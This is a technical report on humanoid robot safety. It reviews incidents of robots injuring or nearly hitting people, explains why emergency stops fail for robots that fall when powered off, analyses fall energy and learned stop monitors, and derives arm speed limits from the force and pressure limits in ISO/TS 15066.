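Unitree unveiled the H2-X on 21 October 2026 and presents it as a robot for security and rescue work. Mint reports that the robot stumbled during a side flip the next day and part of its leg came off. The report includes no explanation from the company. A barrier that keeps people out of kicking range may not protect them from a piece of leg that breaks off at speed, so guarding against this kind of failure requires structural tests as well as more distance.

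Software that controls movement can also fail. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes a robot that thrashed during a test and knocked over the computer controlling it. According to the summary, the software meant to restore the robot's balance was badly tuned, and only a complete power cut stopped the thrashing. Landymore, a writer at Futurism, reports that a Figure AI whistleblower recalled a robot that suddenly malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and gashed a steel refrigerator door.

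The Chengdu case may belong here too. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) says the robot suddenly left its preset path and moved toward the crowd. A slipping foot, a navigation error or a wrong command could have caused this, and the magazine does not say which.

### Clips that nobody has explained

In other videos, even the basic facts are unclear. In September 2026 a clip showed a robot kicking an object out of a man's hands. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* reports that this happened in a laboratory in Shaoxing, where kicks passed close to an engineer's face and one hit his phone. Таралеж's *Хуманоиден робот заби ритник на оператора си по време на демонстрация* describes what appears to be the same clip, but places it at a public demonstration and identifies the object as a remote control. The Bulgarian article gives a preprogrammed movement as the most likely cause.

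At IROS 2026, a robotics conference, a G1 in a helmet and boxing gloves kicked a small hopping drone out of the demonstration area and into a space open to visitors. An operator may have ordered the kick, but the robot's software may equally have initiated it to clear an obstacle, which would make this the most important near miss on record. Libero's *Pericolo o scena organizzata?* says that the footage cannot show which happened and that neither company has commented.

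Some of these scenes may be staged. In a clip from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer shoves a robot after it doesn't shake his hand, and the robot advances on him, kicking and flailing. Commenters called it pure show, according to Infobae. The site also describes a video of a humanoid hitting several workers. Some posts place it in Indonesia, but nobody has identified the model or the cause. Neither clip should count as evidence for or against any model's safety until someone produces the robot's logs.

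### Distance, and what the cases say about AI

In six of the seven cases listed, the robot reached a person or a table. Enough clear space and a solid barrier would probably have prevented the harm in all six, whether the immediate cause was a fixed routine, an operator or a fault. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) offers limited supporting evidence. Several robots went out of control in Beijing in August 2026, some hit barriers, and the summary mentions only property damage. Distance also matters when a robot doesn't hit anyone. NDTV reports that a Unitree robot in Macau frightened an elderly woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment.

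Venues can keep spectators away from robots at little cost, but they do not do so consistently. An amusement-park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business. At the manager's park, each show has an operator and a safety attendant, and staff clear the crowd before any large movement. The manager said that no common standard requires these precautions and that they depend entirely on the venue. 中国新闻周刊 also cites an estimate that robot rentals in China were worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and a forecast that they will exceed 10 billion in 2026.

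These cases show little about how well an AI chooses a robot's actions, because in most of them a person or a fixed programme had apparently chosen the movement. Database labels can obscure this. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) classifies the Xiangyang robot's task as "Reasoning with knowledge structures/planning", although a worker was steering it by remote control. Counting AI errors from such labels would give the wrong total.

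The lack of confirmed injuries from AI decisions is not evidence that those decisions are safe, because robots that choose their own actions have spent far less time near the public than robots that dance. None of the accounts attributes an injury to remote hacking or to an AI acting against its operators' instructions. The injuries so far look like ordinary malfunctions and misuse.

### Why the makers' clean record is weak evidence

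In July 2026, humanoid makers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by one of the robots, Mint reported. The girl in Xiangyang had lost her teeth eight months earlier, but her case became widely known only in August, when her family was disputing compensation. The makers may not have heard of it, or may not have considered it serious. Their statement covered only what they knew, and nobody had a reliable way to tell them about incidents. The accounts of the later incidents in Shaoxing, Medellín and Hangzhou mention no serious injury or death.

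Even if no humanoid has killed anyone, that would prove little about their safety. Few humanoids existed before 2026, factories kept many of theirs away from people, and a show may last only minutes. If, for example, 20,000 robots had each run near people for an hour a day for a year without a death, they would have run for a combined 7.3 million hours. The rule of three would then put the death rate below about one death per 2.4 million hours. A fleet of 500,000 robots working ten hours a day would run for 5 million hours daily, so that record would not rule out two deaths a day, though the real rate could be far lower.

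The robots in this record are also mostly small. A G1 weighs about 35 kg, and some newer models weigh more than twice as much. The calculation assumes that every death would become public. Experts who spoke to 中国新闻周刊 want accident reporting for robots in public places, which suggests that venues can still leave injuries unreported. The cases that become public tend to involve a striking video or an angry family, and a bruise in a warehouse with no camera would probably go unrecorded.

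### What a useful incident report would contain

An official report made an accident at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, traceable, but left it unclear how badly an engineer was hurt. The machine was an industrial robot for moving aluminium parts, not a humanoid. Someone had forgotten to switch it off, and it pinned the engineer, who was programming nearby robots. Another worker had to press the emergency stop. Witnesses described metal claws digging into the engineer's back and arm. The report to the authorities recorded a cut on the left hand, according to Infobae.

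In Xiangyang, the family asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's operating logs and the investigation report. They had received none of them by late August, when 紫牛新闻 published its account. Any incident report should include those documents, along with the robot's model, serial number and software version, which would have prevented the confusion over Medellín. It should also specify whether a recorded routine, a person or an AI model was controlling the movements, and include the commands and sensor readings from the minute before contact as evidence.

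Investigators also need the measured distance to the nearest person, the type of barrier, the unedited video and a medical description of the injury. They need to know when someone first tried to stop the robot and how long it then took to stop, because that delay was the main failure in Cupertino. Near misses should go into the same file. The engineer in Shaoxing only dropped a phone, but the same kick a little closer could have broken his jaw. The maker should also report how many hours robots of that model have run near people, so others can calculate an accident rate.

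## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

The employees who held on to the dancing robot in Cupertino had no good way to stop it. A button that cut its power would have ended the dance at once, but like any legged humanoid, the robot might then have fallen onto the people holding it.

### Why cutting the power normally works

The ordinary emergency stop rests on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. When someone presses the red button on a saw or a bolted-down robot arm, switches called contactors cut power to the motors, and the machine brakes or coasts to a halt. It then needs neither electricity nor software to stay still.

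Engineers can easily calculate how reliable such a stop is, because contactors are simple parts with known failure rates. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical Siemens design with two monitored contactors. The whole chain from button to motor has a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHd) of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, or one dangerous failure in roughly 136 million hours, which is better than the strictest performance level requires.

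A walking robot has no comparable resting state. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". A study group of the engineers' association IEEE (2025) points out that even with every joint braked, a humanoid may still topple when the power is off, like a shop mannequin whose feet aren't fixed to the floor. Most robot safety standards apply to machines that are bolted down or stand on a stable base, so the people who wrote them never had to deal with this problem.

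Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, added an external safety controller to an earlier version of the robot, which then fell whenever communication with the controller failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, speaking as Agility's product chief, told a trade-fair audience that the humanoid industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability".

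### The three stop categories

The standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the definitions, and the last column of the table below applies them to a two-legged robot.

| Category | What happens to the power | Effect on a walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | The robot falls |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has halted, then goes off | The robot halts, then falls unless it has reached a pose it can hold without power |
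| 2 | It stays on during and after the halt | The robot can keep standing for as long as its balance controller works |

wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a German sensor maker, explains that engineers may use a category 2 stop only to change a machine's operating mode, not to shut it down in an emergency, even though category 2 seems the natural choice for a humanoid. A machine whose motors still have power can start moving again if something else goes wrong. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility gave Digit a category 1 stop and an onboard safety controller whose functions meet performance level d. A category 1 stop cuts power once the robot has halted, so the robot's final pose matters as much as the halt.

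Category 1 and 2 stops both depend on the balance controller, which is sometimes the part that has failed. The Unitree H1 that thrashed during a test stopped only when someone cut its power completely. A legged robot therefore still needs a category 0 stop as a last resort, even though it makes the robot fall. A person or a device has to choose between a controlled stop and a category 0 stop in a fraction of a second.

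### Stopping in mid-step

How quickly a humanoid can stop depends on whether one or both of its feet are on the ground. With both feet down (double support), it has a fairly wide base and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air (single support), its body is usually already moving past the other foot, and it tips over if it freezes. To stop without falling, it first has to finish the step and put the foot in the right place.

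Engineers call that place the capture point. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg, it lies v√(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the forward speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration of gravity. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.7 m up, the distance is about 27 cm at 1 m/s, which the robot can easily cover in one step. At 3 m/s it is about 80 cm, too far for a small robot to reach in one stride, so the robot needs several steps to stop.

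Braking too hard can make a humanoid fall by pushing it past the point where its controller can recover, whereas most machines are safer the faster they stop. A high-friction floor can make this worse. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, explain that the feet cannot slide slightly to absorb some of the motion, so an abrupt halt tips the robot over the edges of its feet.

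### The Siemens test cell

Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 to test the limits of established methods. The robot works beside a conveyor in a space about 3 m by 1.5 m, where it carries a one-inch cube to another station and puts it down. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter. A light curtain, which is a row of beams that detects anything passing through, guards the open side.

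When something breaks a beam or someone presses the emergency stop, a signal goes to a safety controller, an industrial computer certified for protective functions. The controller sends a stop message to the robot over a wireless link. The PROFIsafe protocol numbers and checks the messages on this link, and a watchdog timer triggers a stop if valid messages no longer arrive. A program on the robot's own Linux computer receives the stop message and tells the balance controller to bring the robot to a balanced stand, and no contactor cuts the power. The robot stays where it is until an operator confirms that it may move again.

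| Step | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the intrusion | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms | Configured setting |
| Controller processes it | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Message crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts | Measurement; configured setting |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
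| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement from video |

The slowest values add up to about 1.12 seconds with the measured wireless delay and 1.27 seconds with the watchdog limit. In the 1.12-second case, the certifiable devices outside the robot take only a tenth of a second. The rest of the delay occurs inside the robot, where Ding and colleagues could measure it but had no accepted way to certify it.

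Ding and colleagues also deliberately interrupted communication by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. They consider this consistent with their timings, although the slowest steps involved in a lost connection add up to only about 1.2 seconds. The "worst case" in such a time budget is the slowest stop measured so far.

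This is a good result for an off-the-shelf robot, and it deals with the same kind of failure that made the earlier Digit fall. But 12 trials without a fall are weak evidence about how often the G1 would fall. A robot that fell in 22% of stops would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the trials do not rule out a fall rate of up to about 22% at the 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that fewer than one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall, the team would need about 3,000 successes in a row, with stops triggered at every stage of the robot's step.

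Ding and colleagues do not claim that their system meets performance level e, although they chose sensors and a controller that can. The final step of the stop in the reference design depends on a pair of contactors with a known failure rate, but in the humanoid cell it depends on a proprietary balance controller and a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has established how often the balance controller fails dangerously or how many of its faults the system would detect, and a standard for such robots is still in draft. The team tentatively compares its stop to category 1. Category 2 seems closer, since the robot keeps its power while it stands, but engineers may not use a category 2 stop in an emergency.

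Better component data would not fully solve this. IEEE's study group argues that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a stop can fail even when nothing has broken. Whether it succeeds depends on what the robot was doing, carrying and standing on. A success rate for stops in specified situations would be more informative, but no published standard yet defines the tests needed to measure it.

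### How far away people need to be

A slow stop has to be made up for with distance. The standard ISO 13855 sets out how far a light curtain must be from the hazard it guards, so that the machine has halted before a person reaches it. The formula that Ding and colleagues use is

S = K × T + C

where S is the separation distance, K the person's approach speed, T the total stopping time and C an allowance for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before it breaks a beam. The standard sets K at 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. With T at 1.12 seconds, K × T is about 1.8 m, and with T at 1.27 seconds it is about 2.0 m. C depends on the smallest object the curtain can detect. For one that detects objects 30 mm across, it adds 128 mm.

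Even the smaller distance is more than the cell's 1.5 m width, so no point inside would be far enough from a curtain along the long edge. If the curtain closed off a short edge instead, the robot would have to stay in roughly the last metre of the cell's 3 m length. The curtain therefore has to stand some way outside the area where the robot works.

The calculation so far is for a stationary robot, but the robot may be walking toward the curtain. At 0.5 m/s, and conservatively assuming it keeps that speed until the end of the stop, it would cover another 0.56 to 0.64 m. The required distance before adding C would then be about 2.4 to 2.7 m. Ding and colleagues limit this added distance by restricting the robot's speed and the points it may walk to.

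The 2024 edition of the standard is better suited to moving machines. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) notes that the new edition adds a changing separation distance for mobile applications. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, which separates the reaching distance from other supplements. But ISO (2024) excludes risks from mechanical failure and from "gravity falls", a category that seems to include a humanoid toppling over after it has stopped.

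IEEE's study group suggests, as an example and not a rule, one way to mark out where a falling robot could land. It draws a circle around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height, then adjusts the shape for the direction and speed of movement. Keeping people out of the basic circle would take about 5.5 m² of floor for a G1, which is 1.32 m tall, and about 10 m² for a robot 1.8 m tall. Even the G1's circle is larger than the whole floor of the Siemens cell.

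### How much energy a fall releases

A standing robot stores energy by being upright. For a rough estimate, model it as a uniform rod of mass m and height L that pivots about its feet. Falling from upright to flat releases mgL/2, and the top of the robot hits the floor at √(3gL). The figures below are illustrative estimates from this model, not measurements. The smaller robot has the dimensions of a G1, and the larger one has an assumed height of 1.8 m.

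| | 35 kg, 1.32 m | 80 kg, 1.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released by the fall | 230 J | 710 J |
| Speed of the head at floor level | 6.2 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Drop that gives a 5 kg weight the same energy | 4.6 m | 14 m |
| Extra energy if moving at 1 m/s | 18 J | 40 J |
| Extra energy if moving at 3 m/s | 160 J | 360 J |

The larger robot releases about three times as much energy in a fall because it is heavier and taller. At walking pace, forward motion adds less than a tenth to that energy for either robot, so stopping a robot removes only a small part of the energy that could injure someone. The rest remains until the robot sits down or falls.

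If a falling robot hit someone, much of this energy would go into the floor and the robot's own joints, and the injury would depend on which part of the robot struck which part of the person. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting injuries. Michele Silva, a functional safety engineer, told Mint that a humanoid that loses power can "fall over and crush you". That is more plausible for the 80 kg machine than for the 35 kg one, though either could badly hurt a small child on the floor.

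### Barriers and standing still

Barriers are the simplest remedy, and they still protect people if every other system fails. Agility Robotics says that each Digit deployed in the field works behind barriers because its category 1 stop and onboard safety controller were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby. Barriers take up floor space and remove most of the benefit of a robot that can work where people do.

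Agility intends its next Digit to work in the same space as people, using an onboard system to detect them and keep a safe distance. If the system failed to detect someone, that would be as dangerous as a gap in the fence. Agility sells the robot and benefits from seeming more careful than its rivals, but it keeps current models behind barriers, which supports its cautious account.

A robot can also prepare for a fall before anything goes wrong. IEEE's study group suggests that when someone comes near, the robot could stop with both feet on the ground and adopt a pose that would make it fall away from that person. This would avoid a stop in mid-step, which is the hardest kind. In a busy pharmacy aisle, though, the robot would spend much of the day standing still, and with people on both sides it would have no safe direction to fall.

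### Predicting whether a stop will work

Several teams have trained neural networks to predict, moment by moment, whether the robot could still stop safely. Sun and colleagues recorded a real G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They replayed the states in a simulator, triggered a stop from many of them and noted whether the robot reached a stable stand without falling or hitting anything. A network learned to predict the result, with extra training data from the moments that were hardest to predict. When its confidence in a safe stop drops below a set threshold, it can trigger a stop early, ideally while a safe one is still possible.

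The threshold sets the balance between missed unsafe states and false alarms. At the most cautious setting in simulation, the network recognised 99.4% of unsafe states but only 62% of the states from which the robot could have stopped safely, and it would have raised a false alarm in the rest. A more balanced setting recognised about 94% of each. On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the floor's friction in simulation, its accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

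Most of the unsafe states in this task came from the robot's upper body hitting something while its legs were still, so the results are more useful for judging the safety of arms near a conveyor than the risk of falls.

A detection rate above 99% does not show that a monitor satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade roughly equivalent to performance level d, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. For a protective function that works continuously, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a percentage of correctly classified states cannot establish that. A limit of 1% failures applies only to functions needed no more than once a year, whereas this monitor checks a walking robot many times a second. The 99% figure also came from simulation, and the rate on the real robot was lower. Three of the four researchers who wrote the Siemens cell study helped develop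 this monitor, and they concede in that study that such a monitor cannot by itself support certification.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Stop, a system with a trained stopping controller and two networks. One network estimates the chance that a stop will succeed, and the other estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable fall. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been favourable five times in a row, over about a tenth of a second. Otherwise its joints switch to damping, which resists movement but doesn't hold the robot up.

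In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. It worked well at speeds below 2 m/s and reached its limit at around 2 to 3 m/s, where the capture point moves out of reach of a single step.

In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall, and Safe-Stop wrongly approved only 31 of those. But it also refused 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. A robot that always tried to stop would have fallen 797 times, while one using Safe-Stop would have fallen 2,288 times, nearly always with its joints damped. Safe-Stop therefore makes bystanders safer only if a damped fall is much less dangerous than a failed stop, which the team did not test.

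The team also ran 150 trials on a real G1, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment of five different movements. The hardest movement led to 28 failures in 30 trials. The three easiest led to 5 failures in 90, a higher rate than in simulation. For the fifth, the paper gives two conflicting figures, 1 failure in 30 trials and a failure rate of 50%. These counts are less certain because the researchers had not recorded the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the networks' own readings. A robot that failed in 5 of every 90 stops, as this one apparently did on the three easiest movements, would have about an even chance of matching the Siemens result of 12 trials without a fall.

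### Controlled collapse

A robot that can't avoid falling can still fall in a way that does less damage. Going limp is the worst option for the robot itself. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that robots without motor torque did worst on all three measures of damage. An ordinary controller that kept running during the fall produced higher contact forces than one that held a default pose. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a passive collapse caused the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several peaks above 400 newtons.

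A robot needs some warning to control its fall. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) pushed a 48 kg Digit with a pole and used a neural network to predict whether it would fall. The network's estimated warning time averaged about one second. In simulation, switching to a recovery controller when the network predicted a fall prevented 97% of falls. But the robot was standing still, and the team ran only about a dozen trials on the real machine. A walking robot that trips would probably give less warning.

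*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined a fall predictor with a controller trained to fall gently, and reduced peak contact forces on a G1 by 68.3% compared with an unprotected fall. The aim was to protect the robot, so training penalized a blow to its head or hands up to 2,000 times as heavily as one to its torso or thighs, and didn't account for people. The controller therefore learned to land on the robot's sturdiest parts, which could do the most harm if they landed on someone. Researchers could add a penalty for falling toward people, but the robot would then have to detect where they were while it was falling.

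The German company Neura Robotics says it designed its 80 kg robot with bystanders in mind. Its founder, David Reger, told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. It would then land within a smaller area than if it toppled, and with its knees bent it would also have less height to fall from. Reger's description is not test evidence, so a buyer should ask for measurements of where the robot lands when a joint fails mid-step and when the whole battery fails.

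A battery failure is harder to handle because a controlled collapse uses power. IEEE's study group has proposed a scale of behaviour after a fault or power loss. At the lowest level, the robot cuts out immediately. At higher levels, it brakes and curls up, or looks around and chooses a safe way down, with enough reserve power in its joints to do so even if the main supply fails. At the top level, it always moves so that a sudden loss of power would not endanger anyone nearby. Reserve power adds weight and another component that can fail, while the top level would restrict how the robot moves whenever it is working.

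### Lighter bodies and wheels

Changes to the robot's body can make a fall less harmful even when the software fails. The energy of a fall is proportional to the robot's weight and height, so a robot that is 20% lighter and 20% shorter releases 36% less energy. Soft surfaces spread the force of the impact, and IEEE's study group also mentions airbags and a low centre of gravity. However, a lighter robot can lift less, and a shorter one cannot reach the upper shelves. An airbag has to inflate in time, which again depends on predicting the fall.

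Wheels solve this problem most fully, provided that the base is wide enough to be stable without active control. If such a robot loses power, its brakes hold it in place, so a category 0 stop works again and engineers can rate it with the usual methods. A heavy load on an outstretched arm, a ramp or a kerb can still tip the robot over, so Yuzhe Qin, a co-founder of Dexmate, overstated the case in telling Mint that the company's wheeled robot "will not fall". But engineers can calculate the safe limits in advance and program the robot to stay within them. Robots that balance on two wheels fall without power, just as legged ones do.

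A wheeled robot cannot climb stairs and may get stuck at a high threshold. This matters little in a pharmacy with level floors but more in a house with several storeys, although stairs were also where the people in Radka and colleagues' study trusted a humanoid least.

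## Limiting the force of a blow or a grip

Even a robot on a wide wheeled base, which may never fall on anyone, can swing an arm into a customer or crush a finger. Engineers have two main ways to protect people near a moving arm. They can make the robot slow down and stop when someone comes close, or keep any contact too weak to injure.

### Keeping clear or touching gently

The first method, speed and separation monitoring, relies on sensors that measure the distance to the nearest person. The second, power and force limiting, allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can strike or press. Both are among the four modes of shared work in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the other two as a monitored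 stop and hand guiding, in which a person leads the arm.

Distance alone cannot protect people from a humanoid that serves them. The Siemens cell called for a gap of about 2 m, but a robot that hands a customer a box of tablets has to come within arm's length. Keeping a distance also fails if the sensors miss someone, while a weak arm limits the force of a blow even then. A robot can use both methods, moving quickly in an empty aisle and, when a person approaches, slowing to a speed at which contact is harmless.

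Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, a standard for industrial robot installations, only an application can count as collaborative, not the robot alone. The robot's tool, task and surroundings all matter, because even a gentle arm can injure someone if it is holding a knife.

### Free blows and clamping

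The effect of a blow depends heavily on whether the person can move away. If a robot's forearm hits someone's chest in open space, the person recoils and the force fades within a fraction of a second. If a wall is behind the person, the body absorbs nearly all the energy of the blow, and the motors may keep pressing afterwards. ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets the limit for sustained contact at half the limit for transient contact, which lasts less than half a second.

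The definitions leave some cases unclear. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) notes that one definition of sustained contact requires only that the body part cannot move freely, while another also requires the force to last. A robot that squeezes a hand against a table and releases it after a tenth of a second could fall under either limit, so two competent engineers could approve forces that differ by a factor of two. The lower limit is safer wherever a wall, table or shelf could trap someone.

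### The limits for each part of the body

The table shows the values that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce from the specification. The limit for brief contact is twice the limit for sustained contact. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the same limits. Stiffness is the force needed to press a body part in by one millimetre, and effective mass is the part of the body's mass that resists the blow.

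| Body region | Sustained limit (N) | Brief limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | None given | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 65 | None given | 75 | 4.4 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 35 | 40 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 360 | 25 | 40 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
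| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 |

The sustained force limit for the chest is about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. Some of the masses differ from the body part's actual weight because they describe how the body moves. Zanella and colleagues note that a typical man's thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but the specification assigns it 75 kg because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it back.

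A robot must also meet pressure limits, since the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. According to DGUV (2019), the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, the specification sets separate limits for force and pressure, for both brief and sustained contact. A broad, flat forearm could therefore meet the pressure limit while exceeding the force limit.

### How researchers set the limits

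The pressure limits come from a study of pain. DGUV reports that researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers, measuring each point three times, to find when a feeling of pressure turns into pain. This threshold differs between people, and in the same person at different times, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*.

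A robot that stays within the limits should not hurt a healthy adult, and one that slightly exceeds them will not necessarily cause harm, because pain normally begins well before injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes a second possible criterion, the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise.

The force limits have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* reports that the limits for blunt impacts and pinching are estimates from earlier literature, and that the specification treats them as preliminary. The doubling for brief blows is also uncertain. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, looked for ethically approved experiments on volunteers that caused nothing worse than a bruise, and found few that involved impacts.

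The institute had by then begun its own experiments, striking and pinching more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) used the results to calculate new limits for all 29 points. The 2025 standard kept the 2016 values, so a maker can comply with it without using this newer evidence.

### How fast an arm may move

A simple model turns the force limits into speed limits. It treats the robot and the struck body part as two masses, with the flesh between them as a spring. On impact the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. From the conservation of momentum, engineers can work out how much kinetic energy has gone into the spring by then:

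½μv² = F²/(2k)

The speed at which the robot and the person approach each other is v = F/√(μk), where F is the peak force, k is the stiffness and μ is the combined effective mass. That mass equals m_R × m_H/(m_R + m_H), where m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is the person's.

For a brief blow to the chest, F is 280 N, k is 25,000 N/m and m_H is 40 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg gives a μ of 4.4 kg, so it may move at up to 0.84 m/s. If a whole 35 kg robot walks into the person as one rigid body, μ is 18.7 kg and the limit drops to 0.41 m/s, about a third of normal walking pace. In both cases the chest absorbs only about 1.6 joules. The same robot would release about 230 joules if it toppled over, so a robot whose arms meet the contact limits can still be dangerous when it falls.

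The next table applies the formula to four body regions. For clamping, it uses the sustained limit and assumes that the body part cannot move, as Zanella and colleagues recommend. The head has no brief limit, so its free-blow speeds are also based on the sustained limit.

| Body region | 5 kg arm, free blow | 35 kg robot, free blow | 5 kg arm, clamping | 35 kg robot, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
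| Chest | 0.84 m/s | 0.41 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Hand | 1.40 m/s | 1.33 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Forehead | 0.22 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Face | 0.16 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.11 m/s | 0.04 m/s |

A free hand is so light that even a heavy robot mostly knocks it aside. A hand lying on a counter cannot move out of the way, so the arm's speed limit drops to a sixth of the limit for a free hand. Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for halving the permitted force for sustained contact without changing the masses in the model. That would let the arm approach the trapped hand at 0.70 m/s, three times the limit by their reasoning.

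The robot's effective mass is the hardest input to determine. The specification's rule adds the load to half the mass of the moving parts, so 5 kg corresponds to an empty-handed arm with 10 kg of moving parts. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticises this rule for often greatly overestimating the mass. Zanella and colleagues agree, but warn that in some poses the rule gives too low a mass and so permits too much speed. A humanoid that swings a bent arm sideways hits mainly with the mass of the arm, while one that thrusts a straight arm forward also hits with much of the mass of its torso. The speed limit for a straight-arm blow to a person's chest could then be much closer to 0.41 m/s than to 0.84 m/s.

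*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* also calls the model too cautious because it assumes that the robot and the person do not rebound. Zanella and colleagues answer convincingly that the force peaks before any rebound begins, so the speed limit is the same whether or not the two bounce apart.

### The head, children and frail people

A blow to the head can cause serious harm that a pain threshold does not measure, such as concussion or damage to an eye. The skull also gives very little, so the force rises steeply. At the specification's limit for the face, the tissue absorbs only about 0.03 joules, roughly a fiftieth of the limit for a brief blow to the chest. ISO/TS 15066 therefore requires designers to prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable. The head speeds in the table show how little margin there is if prevention fails,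 and do not make slow contact with the head acceptable.

The same caution applies to the throat. The model allows a fairly fast blow to the neck, 1.36 m/s with the 5 kg arm, mostly because the neck's effective mass is small. This doesn't mean a blow to the windpipe would be safe.

The volunteers in Mainz were healthy adults, so their results don't establish safe limits for children or frail people. A force that is only uncomfortable for a younger adult may injure an older person with thin skin or brittle bones. Someone with nerve damage may not feel pain in time to pull away.

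Engineers cannot fix this just by putting a child's weight into the formula. If a child's chest had an effective mass of 10 kg and nothing else changed, the permitted speed for the 5 kg arm would rise from 0.84 to 0.97 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily. They would also have to lower the force limit, and the specification gives none for children.

A robot's hands often move at about the height of a small child's face, which makes the problem worse. A cautious designer could apply the adult face limit wherever children might be present, but at 0.16 m/s the arm would take about five seconds to move a cup 80 cm. That limit would still be based on adult data, so a maker that claims its robot cannot injure a child has to justify a lower limit of its own.

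### A crate, a hot pan and a knife

Anything the robot carries adds to its effective mass. A 10 kg crate raises the arm's effective mass from 5 to 15 kg, which lowers its speed limit for a free blow to the chest from 0.84 to 0.54 m/s.

The formula is much less useful for a hot pan. A 2 kg pan lowers the speed limit only to 0.73 m/s, but the pan can burn someone at any speed, and a slight bump may spill the oil. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe a similar indirect danger in parks, where a litter-collecting robot could knock over a charcoal grill and scatter embers.

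A 200 g kitchen knife barely lowers the speed limit, from 0.84 to 0.83 m/s. But if its tip has an area of one square millimetre, a push of 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water, produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm², which Zanella and colleagues associate with a needle. By the same formula, the arm would reach 10 N at only 3 cm/s. A blade also cuts flesh instead of just compressing it.

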